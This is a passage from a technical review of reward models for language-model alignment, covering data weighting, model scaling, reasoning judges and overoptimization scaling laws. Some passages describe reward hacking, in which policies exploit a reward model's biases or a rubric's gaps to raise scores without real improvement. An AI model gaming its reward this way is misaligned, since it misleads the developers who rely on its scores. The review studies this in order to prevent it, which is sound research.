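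Finding good weights requires some trusted pairs, and Driss and colleagues tested how best to use them. They combined up to 6,796 trusted pairs in science, math and coding with 33,000 human votes. For every number of trusted pairs they tried, it worked best to use 250 to set the weights and train on the rest. This beat both training on all the trusted pairs and using all of them to set the weights.

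Weights also work for pairs that weren't available when the researchers fitted them. A simple formula with 4,609 parameters predicted a pair's weight from numerical representations of its prompt and answers. The researchers fitted the formula on a set with 45,000 human votes, and it also improved training on all 155,000 votes.

Discarding pairs was riskier. When two of the selection methods kept only the 10% of pairs they scored highest, the loss on new pairs rose above 1.7, far worse than the 0.69 from giving every answer a 50% chance. In one of these selections, people had preferred the shorter answer in 81% of the pairs, compared with 40% in the full data. (The paper's main text describes the skew as favoring longer answers, but its counts show the opposite.)

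Weighting has limits. The researchers report most results as losses, which reflect confidence as well as accuracy. The lower loss on science, math and coding pairs, for example, means the typical probability of the preferred answer rose only from 52% to 57%. The weights can also overfit the trusted set. In one experiment, the first few adjustments to the weights improved results on new pairs, but later ones made those results worse.

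### Using the strength of a preference

Developers can also get more from each pair by using the strength of the preference, as the Llama 2 and HelpSteer2 teams did. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, sort small groups of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then train the reward model to reproduce that order. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the score differences between the preferred and rejected answers, the probability of the correct order is the product of terms of the form

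exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + the sum of exp(s) over all weaker comparisons + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with no score difference, which is always ranked last. This teaches the model to give the preferred answer the higher score. For a group of one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The study tested several measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Using the agreement among the four raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 points over standard training, and the method matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. It needs four judgements per pair, so it saves money only for developers who already collect several judgements for each one.

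Cheaper measures of strength worked less well. Using annotators' own ratings of each preference as slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times did not help, although quick choices often indicate strong preferences. The researchers think this may be because annotators also spent time rating the strength of their preferences and explaining their choices.

A language model can also supply the ratings. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 to rate how much better each preferred answer was, and required the reward model to give larger score differences for stronger preferences. Accuracy on Anthropic's HH-RLHF test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%, about as much as doubling the data usually adds.

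### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

Weighting and strength ratings both require labels, so a developer could save more by predicting which pairs are worth labelling. One simple rule is to avoid pairs whose answers are nearly the same. Shen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and kept pairs with a similarity below 0.8. Compared with random samples of the same size, these pairs often improved a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with 1 billion or more.

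Active selection uses the current model to decide which pairs to label next. The usual argument is that a label carries the most information when the model can't predict it. In the Bradley-Terry model, this information is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. It is 0.25 when q is 50% and 0.09 when q is 90%. But a model may be unsure because it hasn't learned something or because people disagree. More labels on pairs that people disagree about mostly confirm the disagreement.

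Recent results are mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) repeatedly chose batches of 50 pairs from HH-RLHF, labelled them and retrained a reward model's output layer. It then used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers to new prompts. The method's lead was widest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, an older statistical rule for choosing measurements that together make estimates as precise as possible. Two other reward models judged the chosen answers, so the gains show agreement with those models, not with people.

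*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared uncertainty-based active selection with random selection, using the same number of labels for each, and found that active selection had trouble doing better. The experiment used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the result may not fully apply to reward models. Random selection takes almost no effort, so a developer who wants to use active selection should first check that it beats a random sample of the same size.

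## What a larger model adds when the data are good

Better preference pairs raise a reward model's accuracy without making it more expensive to run, and small models trained on good data beat much larger models trained on worse data. But when models are trained on the same data, the larger ones are usually more accurate, especially at checking facts and at ignoring a misleading style.

### Seven models trained on the same pairs

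Skywork-Reward-V2 provides the clearest comparison. Liu and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models and three Llama models on the same 26 million curated pairs. The table shows each model's average over the seven benchmarks, its accuracy on three sections of RewardBench 2, and its accuracy on the RM-Bench comparisons in which the wrong answer has the fancier style. The last row is INF-ORM, the best earlier open reward model, which another team trained on different data.

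| Reward model | Average | Factual accuracy | Math | Several right answers | Misleading style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 70.9 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 34.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 75.2 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 48.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 77.8 | 77.3 | 73.2 | 67.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 79.3 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 72.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 72.3 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
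| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85.8 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 73.8 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 86.2 | 54.0 |

Going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, about 1.5 doublings, raises the Qwen average by 4.3 points, or 2.9 points per doubling. The gain falls to 2.1 points per doubling between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and to 1.5 between 4 and 8 billion. A ceiling on test scores can't explain this slowdown, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores higher than the Qwen model of the same size. The early studies of human comparisons found gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points per doubling, but their labels were noisier.

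Size helps much more with some judgements than with others. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy rises by 21.6 points on factual judgements but by only 5.4 on math. A likely reason is that larger language models know more facts and can therefore spot more false claims.

A larger model helps most on questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. To do well on these, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap in score between right and wrong answers must be wider than the spread among the right ones. The small models often fail to do this, and pairwise accuracy alone would not show it.

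The larger models are also harder to mislead with style. When the right answer has the fancier style, all four Qwen models choose correctly 90% to 93% of the time. When the wrong answer has it, accuracy rises from 54.8% in the smallest model to 70.1% in the largest. WorldPM's larger models also came to rely less on style.

The pattern also holds for human judgements. On a private set of human preferences, the Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters agreed with people 71.0% and 75.6% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the largest Llama model and 74.3% for GPT-4o.

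### How a 1.7-billion-parameter model beats one with 70 billion

The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 75.2, while INF-ORM, which has about 41 times as many parameters, averages 73.8. The two models also differ in their training data, so this result is consistent with a benefit from size.

INF-ORM is about 5.4 doublings larger. If each doubling adds 1.5 to 2.3 points, its size should put it 8 to 12 points ahead. It trails by 1.4 instead, so the better data would have to add roughly 9 to 14 points. A comparison at a fixed size gives a similar figure. The Skywork team trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on the curated pairs, and the resulting model averages 74.0. Another team's reward model with the same base model averages 8.2 points lower, at 65.8, though some of that difference may come from the training method.

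The small model still scores lower than INF-ORM on two of the seven benchmarks, by 4.8 points on RewardBench and 8.2 on RewardBench 2. About three-quarters of the RewardBench 2 gap comes from questions with several right answers. The small model also trails by 8.3 points on factual accuracy and 7.3 on safety, but it is slightly ahead on math and on following precise instructions. Good data made up for its smaller size on most tests, but not on those that require knowledge or giving equally good answers similar scores.

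Liu and colleagues did not train a 70-billion-parameter model on the curated pairs, because it would have been expensive to train and difficult to deploy. If the gains in the Qwen series kept shrinking at the same rate, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters would add about 3 points.

### Two models of the same size, 6.5 points apart

The Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters were trained on the same preference pairs, yet the Llama model scores 6.5 points higher. If each doubling in size adds 1.5 points, a Qwen model would need to be about 20 times as large to match it. The gap is largest on RM-Bench (10.2 points) and smallest on RewardBench (2.7).

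Among the Llama models, only the one with 8 billion parameters has an advantage. The two smaller ones score within a point of what the Qwen trend predicts for their size. Two explanations are possible, though both are guesses. The 8-billion-parameter model comes from a different release than the smaller two. The curation may also have suited it, since the Skywork team ran early experiments on this base model. If the reward models that filtered the pairs were also built on it, the remaining labels could be unusually easy for it to learn.

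Results for other base models are just as uneven. On the same curated pairs, Gemma 2 9B averages 82.8 and Qwen2.5 7B averages 75.4. Gemma 3 1B averages 76.3, which is higher than Qwen2.5 7B, and Gemma 3 4B scores only 0.8 points more than the 1B model. A developer can't use the gain from size in one model family to predict the gain in another.

### Controlled comparisons of base models and data

Malik and colleagues tested these choices more systematically for the RewardBench 2 paper by training 120 reward models. They used two sets of pairs: the 80,000 from the 2024 Skywork project and 270,000 that GPT-4o labelled for Tulu 3, a family of open chat models from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows the best RewardBench 2 score for each combination. A "raw" model has learned only to continue text, while a "chat" model has also learned to follow instructions.

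| Base model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, chat | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, raw | – | – | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B, chat | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | – | – | 76.1 |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.7 to 4.0 points, or about 1 point per doubling. The Qwen trend predicts a similar total gain of 3 points. Training the smaller Llama chat model on both sets of pairs instead of one adds 2.3 to 3.4 points, about as much as making the model nine times as large.

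For Tulu, the larger model's lead grew from 2.7 points with one set of pairs to 4.0 with both, whereas it should have shrunk if good data made size unnecessary. This is only one comparison, and the difference is small. The benefit of size may also be greater than the table shows, because Malik and colleagues tried many training settings on the smaller models but only selected settings on the larger ones.

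The 70-billion-parameter models improved on mostly the same kinds of questions as the larger Skywork models. With Llama, accuracy rose by 7.0 points on factual questions, 8.2 on math and 11.9 on questions with several right answers. But the 70-billion-parameter models were worse at rejecting off-topic answers, by 4.2 points with Llama and 11.1 with Tulu.

The choice of base model mattered more than size. All the 8-billion-parameter models in the table descend from the same raw Llama model, but the reward model built on the Llama chat version scores 7.9 points higher than the one built on the raw version. Strengths and weaknesses also carry over from the base model to the reward model. Qwen's chat models are good at math, and the 7-billion-parameter reward model built on one scores 71.6% on math, more than either 70-billion-parameter model. Using a later version of Tulu 3 8B as the base, one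 that had been through preference training, improved most scores but lowered the safety score from 89.8% to 86.0%.

Reward models also slightly favor answers from their own base model or its relatives. Malik and colleagues found this by having reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. A test built from one model's answers could therefore give an advantage to reward models from the same family.

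Training settings can matter more than all of these choices. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model's weights. After two passes through the Tulu pairs, the Tulu 8B reward model scored 63.5 at a rate of 0.000003 but only 52.9 at 0.00002. At the lower rate, a second pass raised the score from 60.0 to 63.5 and a third lowered it to 61.9. Researchers usually stop after one pass to avoid overfitting, which OpenAI saw with InstructGPT, but eight of the 18 best combinations used two. Comparing different teams' models is therefore of little use for judging the effect of size unless the teams tuned their settings equally well.

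Size also can't replace training on the right kind of input. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on answers about long documents. Once the text exceeded about 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell below 50% even for models with 70 billion parameters. On the full benchmark, where guessing would score 37.5, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 27.0 and a 70-billion-parameter one scored 37.8. Training the smaller model on long documents raised its score to 40.5, which was higher than the larger model's score but not much better than guessing.

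### Reasoning before giving a verdict

A developer can use more computing power on each judgement instead of using a larger model. A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative reward model can reason for longer, or write several assessments and combine them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, did this with DeepSeek-GRM, which they built on Gemma 2 27B. It works in three steps:

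1. The model reads the question and the answers and writes principles for judging them.
2. It critiques each answer according to those principles.
3. It scores each answer from 1 to 10.

During training, the model earned +1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 if it didn't. At judgement time it can repeat all three steps k times, and an answer's final score is the sum:

total score = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ

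Summing reduces the effect of any one bad assessment and makes the scores finer, since 32 assessments can give totals from 32 to 320. The team also trained a scalar model, called a meta reward model, to predict which assessments were correct, so that they could leave the weak ones out of the total.

| Method (all 27B) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 69.9 |
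| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments with meta reward model | 72.8 |

With one assessment, the generative model did better on RewardBench and RMB but worse on both parts of PPE. Liu and colleagues report that repeated sampling improved accuracy more than larger models of up to 671 billion parameters did. This doesn't mean that repeated sampling takes less compute, since DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

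In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 22,000 artificial preference pairs to train judges to reason. Most of the rejected answers responded to an altered version of the question, and the rest were wrong solutions to math problems. To stop the judge from favoring whichever answer came first, they rewarded it only if it chose correctly in both orders.

On PPE, J1 averaged 59.8 with 8 billion parameters and 69.6 with 70 billion. The Llama models it was trained from scored 55.5 and 65.8, so training them to reason added about 4 points to each and left the gap between them at about 10 points.

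*RM-R1* (2025) describes a model that first identifies the type of task, then writes a rubric (a list of criteria) and reasons through it. The model improved with size and with more compute at judgement time. One 32-billion-parameter version scores 92.9% on RewardBench and 79.1% on RM-Bench. The Skywork scalar model built on Qwen3 8B scores higher on both, at 93.7% and 82.6%.

Longer reasoning helps most with problems that a judge can work out from the question itself, because it can't easily supply a fact that the model never learned. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 86.2% at its highest. Its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on logic questions, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. The best Skywork model from the table, by contrast, scored 76.6% on knowledge and 75.5% on logic.

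### A judge that stops improving after 3,000 examples

A newer method needs very little training data. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers by them. A much larger teacher model, with 235 billion parameters, prepared the training examples. It analyzed the preferred and rejected answers separately, quoted the evidence for each point, and wrote a short rubric explaining the difference. The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge using it chose the preferred answer.

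In one example, a user asked for an executive summary of a website. A judge without a rubric chose a long, formatted answer that broke off mid-sentence. The trained rubric writer added a rule that the summary must be complete, and the judge then chose the shorter answer.

The table shows results for the version built on Qwen3 8B, averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
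| No rubric | 76.4 |
| Rubric written without comparing the answers first | 79.0 |
| CDRRM, judge not trained | 85.8 |
| CDRRM, judge trained on 3,000 examples | 87.0 |

The judge improved clearly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then leveled off between 3,000 and 20,000. The rubric writer leveled off sooner. Training on 1,000 examples gave an average of 85.6, and training on 12,000 gave 86.0. Liu and colleagues think rubrics make the judge's task so simple that it needs few examples. Another possible reason is that both models already have most of the knowledge they need and are mainly learning a procedure from the teacher.

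A larger model still helped after more data had stopped helping. Moving from 8 to 14 billion parameters raised the average score from 87.0 to 88.3, or about 1.6 points per doubling of model size. This supports the view that data and size contribute different things.

CDRRM and one of the Skywork models both start from Qwen3 8B, so their results are easy to compare. With 6,000 examples in total, CDRRM scores 92.0% on RewardBench and 85.8% on RM-Bench. The Skywork model, trained on 26 million pairs, scores 93.7% and 82.6%. CDRRM's lead on RM-Bench comes from the comparisons with misleading style, where it scores 81.0% and the Skywork model scores 70.1%. But CDRRM's examples contain the judgement of a teacher model about 30 times its size, which means much of its accuracy still comes from a large model.

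*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a policy trained against an incomplete rubric can exploit what the rubric leaves out, raising its scores without improving the quality of its output.

### What extra votes add and what they cost

With 32 votes per comparison, J1's average on PPE rose by 1.5 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. The gains are small because voting only makes the judge's usual choice more certain, which helps on pairs it usually gets right and hurts on pairs it usually gets wrong. A majority of 31 independent votes is right about 87% of the time if each vote is right 60% of the time, but only about 13% of the time if each vote is right 40% of the time.

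In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human comparisons. The generative models ranked answers more accurately, though they had also learned from the annotators' written reasons. Extra votes from a judge improved the trained policy, with diminishing returns. Using eight votes instead of one from a 3-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 36.4 to 37.8. A single vote from an 8-billion-parameter judge gave 38.7, with roughly a third of the computing power needed for the eight votes.

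Comparing answers in pairs multiplies the number of judgements needed to train a policy. If the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, a scalar model needs 16 scores. Sorting the answers by pairwise comparison takes about 64 judgements, and comparing each one with eight fixed reference answers takes 128. With eight votes per comparison, these become 512 and 1,024. Wang and colleagues present the reference answers as the more efficient method, but by their formulas it takes fewer comparisons than sorting in this example only with fewer than four references.

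The next table shows the estimated computation needed to compare two answers, relative to the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The estimates assume a 200-token prompt, 400-token answers and 1,000-token written assessments, and that computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A judge processes the prompt and answers once, even if it writes several assessments. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two parts of PPE.

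| Reward model | Relative compute | Accuracy on PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 80.4 |
| J1 8B, one assessment | 1.7 | 59.8 |
| J1 8B, 32 assessments | 28 | 61.3 |
| J1 70B, one assessment | 15 | 69.6 |
| J1 70B, 32 assessments | 241 | 70.4 |

For J1, a larger model is a much better use of computing power than more votes from a smaller one. One assessment from the 70-billion-parameter version takes about half as much computation as 32 from the smaller version and is 8.3 points more accurate.

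The 1.7-billion-parameter scalar model nearly matches the large J1 model with an estimated one-seventieth or so of the computation. The Skywork models trained on over a thousand times as many pairs, so this isn't a fair test of reasoning against scoring, but it does show that good data can replace a great deal of computing power at judgement time. The estimate understates the scalar model's practical advantage, because a model writes its tokens one after another but can read a whole answer at once.

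These computing demands matter most while a policy is training, because the reward model may have to score millions of answers. A dataset needs to be labelled only once, so a slow, careful judge is more practical for that task. A developer can then train a small scalar model on the judge's labels, as the Skywork team did with labels from LLM judges.

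## Whether higher accuracy produces better-trained models

Developers want accurate reward models so that they can get better policies, but most of the studies described so far measure only accuracy. Higher accuracy usually helps. It predicts the results of best-of-N sampling well and the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, because reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the reward model scores the policy's likely answers and on how well the reward model suits that policy. A gain on only one benchmark predicts neither result well.

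### Gains that don't carry over to other tests

Before building Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the others, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, results on the other benchmarks did not reliably improve, and some got worse.

The top models were also very similar, with 16 of the best 20 on RewardBench sharing a base model, directly or indirectly, or having trained on nearly the same data. Several teams had tried new loss functions on models built from Gemma 2 27B, the base of the larger 2024 Skywork model. None of these models beat the Skywork model on average over seven tests. One of them, LDL-Reward, scored higher on RewardBench (95.0% against 94.3%) but had a slightly lower average (71.0 against 71.2).

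Results can differ widely between tests, as they did for the 2024 Skywork models. The table compares the second version of those models with the main V2 model.

| Test | 2024, 8B | 2024, 27B | V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 94.3 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 84.1 |
| PPE, human votes | 62.2 | 63.6 | 77.3 |
| PPE, correct answers | 62.5 | 61.9 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 66.6 | 69.4 | 86.4 |
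| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 67.6 | 92.8 |
| RM-Bench, misleading style only | 49.3 | 42.1 | 86.5 |

On RewardBench, V2 leads the larger 2024 model by only 2 points. On the RM-Bench comparisons in which the wrong answer has the fancier style, V2 leads it by 44 points, and both 2024 models do worse than guessing. The larger 2024 model is right 88.9% of the time when the correct answer has the fancier style, so it often follows style instead of content. The training data are probably responsible, since a 9-billion-parameter model that *Patterning in Practice* trained on the same pairs scored 42.4% when the wrong answer had the fancier style.

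Tuning to RewardBench may explain part of the gap, even without contamination. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other teams' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark. Researchers still use the first version, but often alongside a harder test. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) pairs it with RM-Bench because RewardBench rarely reveals when a reward model is swayed by style or misses small errors.

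### The leading reward models in 2026

The V2 model with 8 billion parameters has the highest score, 84.1%, in the table of top models in Malik and colleagues' paper on RewardBench 2. Two LMUnit judges with about nine times as many parameters come next (82.1% and 80.5%), followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge (79.5%). Gemini does much better than the V2 model on math, with 89.8% against 77.6%.

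In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported a slightly higher average across three benchmarks for a generative reward model built on Qwen3.5 27B. The last row shows the experimental V2 model that was also trained on flipped pairs.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM, 27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Skill-RM, 122B | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
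| Skywork-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B, with flipped pairs | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

A small scalar model from July 2025 was therefore still at or near the top almost a year later. Judges that reason do better on JudgeBench, where Kimi-K3 scored 93.5%, well above every score in the table.

### How overoptimization depends on the reward model

To learn whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy, researchers have to measure the true quality of the policy's answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They used each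 smaller model to improve a policy and tracked the large model's score for the policy's answers, which they treated as the answers' true quality.

The true score first rose and then fell as they optimized harder. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point. For best-of-N sampling it is

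KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the true gain R followed

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how fast the policy improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's flaws reduce that improvement. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β), where it equals α² / (4β). Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the value of d where it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

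Larger reward models produced higher true scores. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so the benefit came from a smaller β. More data also raised the true score and reduced overoptimization, though the researchers found no equally clean formula for these effects. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much new data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times didn't.

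Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out preference pairs would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of whether model size or the amount of data produced that loss. Their results supported this only weakly. If they are right, a developer choosing between a larger model and a larger dataset can compare the two by held-out loss alone.

They also showed that simple random error can't explain the fall in true quality. If a reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores would partly select for noise, but true quality would still rise, only more slowly. A fall requires a different kind of error. Consistent biases, such as scoring long answers too highly, are a likely cause because a policy can learn to exploit them, unlike random mistakes.

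Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### How much a policy can gain from M comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula for data, which is the upper limit on a policy's improvement described earlier. In their simplified model, people choose M pairs to compare without knowing the answers' quality or the prompts to come. The policy then uses the comparisons to pick an answer to a new prompt, and its KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about quality can be at most K. If σ is the spread in quality and p the chance that an answer is relevant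 to the prompt, the policy's average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Both limits inside the minimum come from the same inequality. For any positive number t, the gain is at most

L / t + t × σ² / 2

where L is either K or log(1 + 2pM). A small t makes the first term large, and a large t does the same to the second. The sum is smallest at t = √(2L) / σ, where it equals σ × √(2L). Best-of-N sampling makes the square root easier to picture, because it gains about σ × √(2 log N) for a divergence of about log N − 1.

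A policy can also get close to this limit. Suppose people compare every possible pair within a small group of answers, which gives a complete ranking of the group. With 300,000 comparisons, the group can contain 774 answers. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant answers from the group at random and picks the highest-ranked. When K and M are large, its gain is at least about

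σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × √(2M))))

The two formulas differ by a factor of at most about √2, because log √M is half of log M. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The policy then ranks each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, and the harm from wrong labels disappears as the group grows.

Ignoring the constants, and assuming K is large enough not to matter, the attainable gain grows with the square root of log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies it by

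√(log 300,000 / log 600) = √(12.61 / 6.40) ≈ 1.40

and doubling the data once more, to 600,000, multiplies it by

√(log 600,000 / log 300,000) = √(13.30 / 12.61) ≈ 1.03

Using 500 times as much data raises the attainable gain by about 40%, and the next doubling adds 2.7%. These figures depend a good deal on the constants. If one answer in a thousand is relevant, the same 500-fold increase raises the attainable gain by 180%, and the next doubling adds about 5%.

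Because the formula takes a minimum, data and optimization should also grow together. If K is much smaller than log(pM), more optimization could still improve the policy. If K is much larger, the policy may be overoptimized. With 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand relevant, the two limits are equal when K is about 6.4, which corresponds to picking the best of roughly 1,600 answers.

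Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It compared 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, all written by a 4-billion-parameter chat model. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then had each model choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest true gain each model reached at any N, the number of answers it chose from.

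For the smallest model with clean labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in gains, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for the square root of M, and 57.1% for M itself. With noisy labels, log M fit this model slightly better than the square root of log M (95.4% against 95.1%), but for the two larger models with clean labels, the square root of log M fit significantly better. The experiment therefore rules out fast growth but barely distinguishes between the two slow forms. Each doubling of M adds the same gain if gains follow log M, and slightly less than the previous doubling if they follow its square root. If accuracy rises by a constant amount per doubling, as it did in the early studies of human comparisons, the square-root form would mean that each extra point of accuracy improves the policy slightly less than the last.

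The formula makes the strong assumptions that answers are unrelated to each other and that their quality follows a bell curve. The second isn't exactly true. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad answers, though the formula still fit the overall results. The experiment also increased the data by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so it can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Nobody has yet tested the formula on human preferences or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, as the experiment only selected or reweighted existing answers.

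### An accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart two scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on that difference. The policy learns by making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If its usual answers all get nearly the same score, it has little to learn from, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

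Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this with reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy:

variance = ½ × average of (r(A) − r(B))²

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards its answers receive, raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this lower bound on training time. The paper also proves two results for a simpler setting, where the policy has a separate parameter for each possible answer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one very good answer far above all the others.

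Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding any information, so the researchers put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Once the scales match, differences in score matter only if they are between answers the policy is likely to write.

In the main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained against six reward models, and ArmoRM's scores served as the ground truth. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. The sixth used ArmoRM's scores, compressed into a narrower range without changing their order.

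| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

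These figures make accuracy look worse than it is. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers give the same ranking, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The negative correlation comes from the sixth model, which the researchers built to have high accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared.

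The last column is more worrying for developers because accuracy on UltraFeedback answers mostly rises as the reward models become less accurate on the policy's own answers. A developer who chose by this kind of test would pick the 0% model, which has the lowest variance of the five and the lowest accuracy on the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

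The best reward model also varied with the policy when the researchers trained several policies against four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance, and the scores it gave rose fastest during training, but the policies trained against it didn't produce the best answers.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

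The best evidence on human opinion comes from Frick and colleagues, who tested PPE against real training results. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine leading reward models each scored all of them. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and a lower-ranked answer the rejected one. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena visitors who didn't know which model was which.

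| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE, correct answers | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene, 8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 60 | 1204 |
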